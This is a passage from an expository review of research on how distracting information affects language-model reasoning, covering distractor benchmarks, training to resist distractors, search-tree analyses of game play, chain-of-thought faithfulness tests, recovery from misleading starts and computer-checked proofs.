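| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 80.0 / 69.0 / 67.2 | 76.0 / 69.8 / 41.4 |

Random documents made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MuSiQue, while look-alike documents lowered it by 50 points. On AIME, look-alikes lowered its score by only 4.5 points, less than random documents did. This may be because a MuSiQue answer is a name or fact in the text, so a similar paragraph can supply a wrong one. The answer to a competition problem has to be calculated, and a document about the same area of mathematics doesn't contain a competing answer.

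DeepSeek-R1 doesn't fit this explanation, because look-alikes lower its score far more on AIME than on MuSiQue. The source of the look-alikes also differs: MuSiQue's came with the original dataset, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the ones for AIME. Gemini may have done well on AIME partly because it was reading distractors it had written. Giving every model look-alikes from several writers would test this.

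The paper's most striking figure is a performance drop of up to 80%. It comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, whose average fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with look-alikes. The average is a harmonic mean:

average = 11 / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s₁₁)

Each s is the score on one test. Low scores strongly affect this kind of average. One of the model's scores, on a customer-service task with software tools, fell from 10.2 to 0.8. That score then contributes 1/0.8 = 1.25 to the denominator, which totals 1.74, while the other ten scores together contribute 0.49.

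With an ordinary average, the same model's score falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45%. Distractors hurt its performance considerably, but the 80% figure mostly reflects a single test on which it did very poorly even without them.

### Similarity and longer reasoning

*Lost in the Noise* also measured how closely each distractor resembled its question. It used a separate model to turn both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, calculated how similar the two lists were, and sorted the pairs into five groups by similarity. As similarity increased, accuracy fell and the tested models wrote more reasoning before they answered. Longer distractors didn't lead to longer reasoning, so the amount of text alone doesn't explain the extra reasoning.

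The paper interprets this to mean that the models examine similar distractors to see whether they are relevant. If so, the models sometimes judge relevance wrongly, rather than using resemblance as a simple heuristic. But the groups contain different questions, and the hard ones may have ended up with distractors that were more similar. Hard questions also tend to lead to long reasoning and wrong answers. Each question appeared with three kinds of distractor, so comparing the more and less similar ones for the same question would remove this problem.

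*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) varies the share of look-alikes among the distractor documents and fills the rest with easy or random ones, which comes closer to separating the effect of resemblance from the effect of the amount of text. The study reports that accuracy doesn't fall in proportion to the share. It measures the fraction of the total accuracy loss that has occurred by the time look-alikes make up 10% of the distractors. If accuracy falls by 20 points overall and 12 of those points are lost by the 10% mark, the fraction is 0.6, while a proportional effect would give 0.1. If the fraction is well above 0.1, a benchmark that starts at one distractor, as GSM-DC does, may already include much of the damage in its first condition.

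### Training models to resist distractors

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on 30,000 of their problems with up to 15 steps. Some versions of the training set had no distractors, and others had a small, medium or large number. The table gives step accuracy on new problems of the same length.

| Distractors in training | Tested without distractors | Tested with distractors | Difference |
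|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 35.9 | 46.1 |
| Light | 67.3 | 64.8 | 2.5 |
| Medium | 69.4 | 65.8 | 3.6 |
| Large | 82.3 | 78.0 | 4.3 |
| Mixed | 78.1 | 73.2 | 4.9 |

Training on many distractors gave the best accuracy with distractors and, unexpectedly, also without them. Yang and colleagues conclude that hard distractors are the most effective training material. But the last column suggests that a small number is enough to teach the model to leave distractors out, since even light distractors nearly closed the gap between the two tests. Training on more of them improved accuracy on both tests, for reasons the experiment doesn't explain.

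The model trained without distractors mostly made errors in the path. In the tests with distractors, it followed a correct path in 41.3% of problems and also got every step right in 35.9%. About 59% of its solutions therefore took a wrong path, and another 5% had only arithmetic errors. So in this one small model, distractors mostly affected which quantities it used.

Training with distractors didn't help much on longer problems. On problems of 16 to 22 steps with distractors, accuracy was 13.2% after training without distractors and 18.6% after training with many. Adding a search that generated several candidate steps and had a second model score them raised accuracy from 18.6% to 24.2%.

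*Lost in the Noise* tried to build a more general resistance to distractors by training models on questions from different sources than its test questions. Training on example solutions usually made the models worse, which the paper attributes to their forgetting earlier abilities. Reinforcement learning worked better. One version rewarded only correct answers, while the other also rewarded the model for identifying useful information. To earn this extra reward, the model had to copy or paraphrase the information between two markers in its reasoning, and a second model compared it with a reference. The aim was to stop rewarding models that reached the right answer without separating the useful information from the rest.

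The table gives the harmonic mean over the 11 tests with look-alike distractors.

| Model | Before training | Reward for answers | Reward for answers and useful information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The extra reward added about two points for each model. For the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from the ordinary reward for correct answers.

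The extra reward looks much more powerful in the paper's results with random documents, partly because of an error. The paper reports that Qwen3-4B's score rises from 35.7 to 55.5, an improvement of 55%. But the harmonic mean of the 11 scores in the same row as the 55.5 is 44.6, which makes the improvement 25%.

During training with the extra reward, the share of reasoning misled by distractors fell steadily, which suggests that the models got better at ignoring irrelevant material. But on MuSiQue with look-alikes, where most of the task is finding the right information among similar paragraphs, the two smaller models did slightly better without the extra reward. Qwen3-4B scored 22.4 with the reward for answers alone and 20.5 with both rewards, and the DeepSeek model scored 34.3 and 30.3.

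## Reasoning models that search in writing

In the stepwise experiment of Aoki and colleagues, naming a distractor was a wrong choice. That isn't necessarily so for a reasoning model, which may calculate how many apples Judy's mother has and then rule her out.

### Visiting a branch and acting on it

Experiments on such models need to count separately how often the model visits a distractor and how often it chooses the distractor. Suppose a model chooses 100 times between Walter and a distractor, Judy's mother. It visits the mother first 60 times, but switches to Walter in 57 of these cases. The distractor ratio r is 0.60 when counting first visits and 0.03 when counting final choices.

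A model that tries two branches in random order starts with the wrong one half the time, so a first-visit ratio of 0.60 isn't evidence of a name cue without the matched baseline. If the model visits Zoe first only 45 times in that baseline, the shared name affects the order of its search. If it also returns from both branches equally often, the name does little more than make the model write more. A name that makes the model less likely to return is a bigger problem.

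Writing out the steps may weaken the effect of some cues. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) used matched pairs of graph problems to isolate features such as the number of arrows pointing to a candidate answer. This number strongly affected models that answered directly but had little effect on a model that wrote a chain of thought. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for shared names.

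### How far a written search reaches

On the hardest part of NLGraph, an older graph benchmark, Rameshkumar and colleagues measured an accuracy of 99% for o3-mini and 96% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 75% for GPT-4o. But these are random graphs, which rarely require much search. The average path in such a graph has a length of about

(ln N − 0.577) / ln(pN) + 0.5

where N is the number of points and p is the probability that any two are connected. The hard graphs have at least 26 points and a p of at least 0.3. At these minimum values each point has about eight neighbours, and the formula gives 1.8 steps. The lookahead L (the rounds of search needed to tell which way leads to the goal) can't exceed the path length, so it also averages at most about 1.8.

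The graphs in the DeepRD benchmark have lookaheads from 2 to 800 and 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches at the start, with ten graphs for each combination. One version of the benchmark gives the model a list of arrows and asks for the whole path. The other turns the arrows into rules about invented words and asks only for the next step of a proof.

On the path task, the reasoning models' accuracy dropped sharply at lookaheads of roughly 100 to 200, and at smaller lookaheads when there were more branches. OpenAI's o3, which the researchers tested on a smaller set, found 10% of paths at lookaheads of 300 and 512 with two branches, and none with more branches. On the proof task, R1 and o3 began to fail at much smaller lookaheads, and accuracy levelled off near 1/2 with two branches and 1/4 with four.

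Those are the rates expected from guessing. The models had lost track of the right branch but weren't biased toward a wrong one, which makes sense because DeepRD doesn't plant a cue on any branch. It measures how far a model can search, so it can't show what a model relies on when a distracting name is available.

Lookahead is only part of the difficulty. The models also failed on long chains without forks, where L is 1, although they did much better there than with two branches. Every model was nearly perfect when the arrows of a chain appeared in path order, so part of the problem is finding the next arrow in a long, unordered list. If a model finds it 99.5% of the time and never rechecks, it gets through 20 steps in 90% of cases, 100 steps in 61% and 300 steps in 22%. A small, constant error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse when lookaheads grow this quickly.

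The error rate may not be constant, though. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's errors on simple deductions rose from about 0.04% at depth 3 to 0.78% at depth 7. With a constant rate per step, they would have risen only to about 0.09%.

### How a written search fails

DeepSeek publishes R1's full reasoning, so Rameshkumar and colleagues could examine it for errors. They sorted the errors by type in 20 traces where R1 found no path and 20 where it gave a wrong one, all with lookaheads of at least 300. A trace can contain more than one type of error.

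| Error | No path found | Wrong path given |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked an arrow partway along | 15 | 13 |
| Overlooked a branch at the start | 5 | 3 |
| Invented an arrow | 2 | 16 |

In the first group, R1 typically rejected the correct branch by mistake and then accurately followed a wrong one to its end. This failure differs from choosing a distractor because of its name, and counting visits to distractors would not detect it. Experiments on reasoning models should therefore also record how often a model rejects the correct branch.

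R1 and o3-mini rarely ran out of space and tended to write less as the lookahead grew. Some newer models also seem to stop too early. On the multiple-choice questions in Tran and Saparov's citation benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 68% and Qwen3.5-35B scored 72%. When the researchers added the option that none of the papers could be reached, which was never correct, the scores fell to 14% and 15%, and the models wrote about half as much. Since nothing else had changed, the easy negative answer must have cut the search short. Stopping at such an answer is also a heuristic, but it affects when to stop searching rather than which premise to choose.

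Gemini 3.8 Flash still scored 97% with the extra option. Across all the benchmark's question types, its accuracy was 83% to 87% for paths of up to 16 papers and fell to 59% for paths of 32. The limit has moved since R1, but it is hard to say how far because the two benchmarks use different tasks.

Current models can also write a program to do the work. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tested this with a hidden formula made of many small terms. The model receives the first terms and 32 examples of the formula's output, and must cancel the known terms' effect to find the next one. A random guess is right one time in 220. The table shows correct answers out of completed attempts.

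| Known terms | Sol 5.6, no code | Sol 5.6, code | Opus 4.8, no code | Opus 4.8, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 |
| 127 | 3/100 | 50/50 | 3/100 | 49/50 |
| 255 | 1/100 | 44/46 | 0/100 | 49/50 |

As with teacher forcing, the model always starts from a correct partial solution. It doesn't have to choose between branches, so the failures without code come from the length of the calculation. A control with two small Qwen3 models suggests that the improvement came from running the code. After the models had solved one step with a program, the researchers left the program in view but no longer let them run anything. Both models then did no better than guessing on the next step, even with three chances to revise.

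### Search trees from a board game

A model can also search a branch correctly and then ignore what it found. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, looked for this in four-in-a-row, where two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board. They ran a tournament of 27 models and analysed 9,696 traces from the 14 that showed their full reasoning.

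GPT-5 turned each trace into a tree of the moves in it. The first level contains the moves the player considered, the second contains the opponent's possible replies, and so on. The researchers instructed GPT-5 to include only moves stated explicitly in the trace, and they checked a sample of its trees against ones made by people.

The deepest line in a trace averaged 1.78 moves, counting each player's move separately, so many traces didn't go beyond the opponent's first reply. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but greater depth didn't predict more wins once the researchers accounted for the number of first moves. This is only a correlation across 14 models. Still, the stronger players looked at more moves that they didn't choose, which is a reason not to treat every visit to a bad branch as an error.

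Chen and colleagues compared four models of how a player chooses a move to find out which parts of the tree mattered. All four score a board with the same formula, based on unblocked groups of pieces and closeness to the centre.

| Choice model | Moves it compares | Boards it scores |
|---|---|---|
| No tree | All legal moves | The board right after each move |
| Myopic | Moves named in the trace | The board right after each move |
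| Full tree | Moves named in the trace | The boards at the end of each written line, assuming both sides play their best option |
| Discount | Moves named in the trace | A weighted mix of earlier and later boards |

Suppose move A leads to a board worth 5, but the trace includes a reply that lowers the value to 1. Move B leads to a board worth 3, and the reply to it lowers the value to 2. The myopic model ranks A higher, while the full-tree model ranks B higher. With equal weight on earlier and later boards, the discount model gives A a value of 3 and B a value of 2.5, so it also ranks A higher.

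The myopic model predicted every language model's moves better than the full-tree model. On turns where the two disagreed and one was right, the myopic model was right 1,236 times and the full-tree model 512 times. In the discount model, the best-fitting weight on later boards was close to zero for every player. In earlier research on people playing the same game, a model with deeper search predicted their moves better than a myopic one.

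This is good evidence that the players didn't choose by scoring the final boards in their written lines. But the trees contain only moves, not the comments around them. If a player writes that a line "loses by force", it may avoid that line for that reason, even if the formula gives the final board a decent score. The written lines also stop at different points, some after the player's own move and some after a reply, which makes their final boards harder to compare. The fit doesn't rule out that the players used their deeper analysis in some other form.

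### Deleting paragraphs from a trace

Chen and colleagues also tested the traces of three models directly. They deleted some paragraphs from each trace, gave the shortened trace back to the model and recorded whether it chose a different move. The table shows how often the move changed.

| Paragraphs missing from the trace | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision and largest rejected branch | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
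| Final decision and whole chosen branch | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| Same, with first-level paragraphs restored | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Same, with deeper paragraphs also restored | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

The written analysis of the chosen move clearly affected the choice, but two of the models usually picked the same move without it, so it wasn't their only basis for choosing. Restoring the first-level paragraphs, which discuss the move and its immediate consequences, almost always returned the models to their original choice, and adding the deeper paragraphs made almost no further difference.

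Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write out deeper analysis but don't act on it. That is plausible, but their test doesn't rule out an indirect effect. A model might work through four moves, decide that the line wins, and only then write that the first move is strong. Deleting the deep analysis leaves this verdict in place, where it can still influence the model's choice. To test for this, one could cut off the trace before the verdict, remove the deep analysis, and have the model write the rest again.

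### Tests that mistake copying for reasoning

A similar problem affects many tests of whether a chain of thought is faithful, meaning that its steps reflect what produced the answer. Researchers often put an error into a finished solution, give the solution back to the model and see whether the answer changes. If errors near the end change the answer most often, the late steps seem to matter most.

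In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) found a simpler reason. Solutions in GSM8K usually end with a line that states the answer, and a model can copy it. For Qwen2.5-3B, corrupting the last third of a solution lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed the answer line and kept all the reasoning, the same kind of corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

Garcia also gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line in 63% to 100% of cases. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was trained on R1's reasoning, but this didn't seem to protect it. The rate was 30% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and about 1% for Qwen2.5-32B, so the problem may be minor in large models.

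A model can depend on its steps while writing a solution, yet skip them and copy the answer when it reads the finished solution back. When Garcia checked the models as they wrote their own solutions, the models had settled on the final answer early in fewer than 5% of cases. Tests that edit a finished trace measure only how a model uses the steps when it reads them, so they can't show whether it settled on the answer before writing them.

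Garcia recommends three controls: checking whether the model can answer from the question alone, noting where the answer appears in the solution, and corrupting each part of the solution in turn. Chen and colleagues partly addressed the second by deleting the final-decision paragraphs first, but praise for a move in a first-level paragraph could still effectively give away the answer.

The same caution applies to the apple problem. If a model writes that Judy's mother is irrelevant and continues with Walter, that statement may have led to the choice, or the model might have chosen Walter anyway. One could test this by replacing the statement with a neutral one, letting the model continue, and comparing how often it returns to the mother in each case.

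### Wording that sets the strategy

A model that can search may not do so on a given problem. In the small models that *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* tested, the first word of the reasoning could determine whether the model searched. Starting with "Okay" or "Alright" usually led to long reasoning that checked and revised earlier steps, while starting with "To" led to a more direct solution.

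When the models could choose their own approach, they often used the wrong one. They tended to answer sums in unusual number bases, such as 6 + 3 in base 7, directly, and forcing them to start with "Okay" improved performance by up to 60%. They tended to reason at length on questions about capital cities, but did better with short responses. A surface feature can therefore influence whether a model checks its reasoning, before any distractor appears.

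The study suggests that this comes from training on solutions that show the right path without explaining the choice. The researchers trained small models on star graphs with two branches, using solutions that went straight down the correct branch. The models became very confident in their first step whether it was right or wrong, and repeated attempts became less likely to find the right branch. Adding a short reason for each choice to the training solutions prevented this decline. The minimal solutions in most distractor experiments also leave out such reasons, so models trained on them may learn which premises to use without learning how to choose them.

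### Recovering from a misleading start

Saparov and He found that a 2022 model rarely returned to the correct proof after a long detour. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) tested recovery in 15 reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. They took a problem that a model reliably solved, let the model write part of its solution, and inserted the beginning of the same model's reasoning about a different problem. They counted the model as having recovered if it still solved the original problem.

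On mathematics problems that every model could normally solve, the models recovered 74.9% of the time on average. A model's skill at mathematics was a poor predictor of how often it recovered.

| Model | Average score on mathematics tests | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0% | 71.8% |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 98.4% |

The interruption did the most damage when it came before the model had written anything of its own. Reasoning models tend to start by restating the question. When Li and Goyal kept this first paragraph in place, average recovery rose above 83.5% for every model except AM-Thinking-32B and LIMO-32B. The paragraph added no information, since the full question was in the prompt either way, but it may have helped the model keep track of the goal.

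Training also affects how often models recover. Small models trained on AM-Thinking-32B's solutions recovered less often than those trained on other teachers' solutions, even though all the solutions were correct. Reinforcement learning then closed the gap. Li and Goyal suggest that imitation shows a model only successful reasoning, while reinforcement learning also rewards it for recovering.

A passage about an unrelated problem is a cruder distraction than Judy's mother, who is part of the story and shares a name with the question. The passage may be easier to recognise as irrelevant, or it may do more damage because it replaces the goal. A closer test would start the model partway down the mother's branch and compare how well it recovers with how it does when started on Zoe's branch.

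### Long proofs with a checker

AI systems produced many computer-checked proofs in 2026, although one might expect models to fail at long proofs if they follow surface cues, lose track of long searches and ignore some of their own analysis. Working with Anthropic's Claude, the mathematician Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and released it on November 20. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a program check every step.

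The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two programs had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

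A model can recover from a wrong choice if a checker catches it. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 steps and a model proposes a usable step 90% of the time. If it can't detect and correct mistakes, its chance of getting all 1,000 steps right is less than one in 10^45. If it can recognise each failure and try again, it needs about 1,100 attempts on average. A misleading cue that halves its success rate to 45% raises that to about 2,200, but the finished proof is just as valid. A model that relies on local heuristics can therefore still produce long, valid reasoning, at least where it can search and check its work.

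Real proofs are harder than this, because Lean rejects invalid steps but accepts irrelevant ones. It would accept a calculation of how many apples Judy's mother has. The model has to detect some other way that the step doesn't help the proof, and until it does, it wastes time and makes the proof longer. A shorter version of the Riemann proof, posted five days after the first, has about 76,000 lines. The original was therefore much longer than necessary, although much of the difference could also come from more compact code.

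A finished proof also doesn't record the branches that Claude tried and abandoned, or how many decisions about direction Alpöge made. It is strong evidence of what a model can achieve with a checker and a mathematician, but it doesn't measure how the model chooses its next premise.

For an open problem, it may be unclear what counts as a distractor. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, published in August. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proven minimum share of the relevant zeros of the Riemann zeta function that satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic didn't expect the techniques to lead to a full proof, so the work could count as a distractor if judged only by progress toward one, even though it produced a new theorem.
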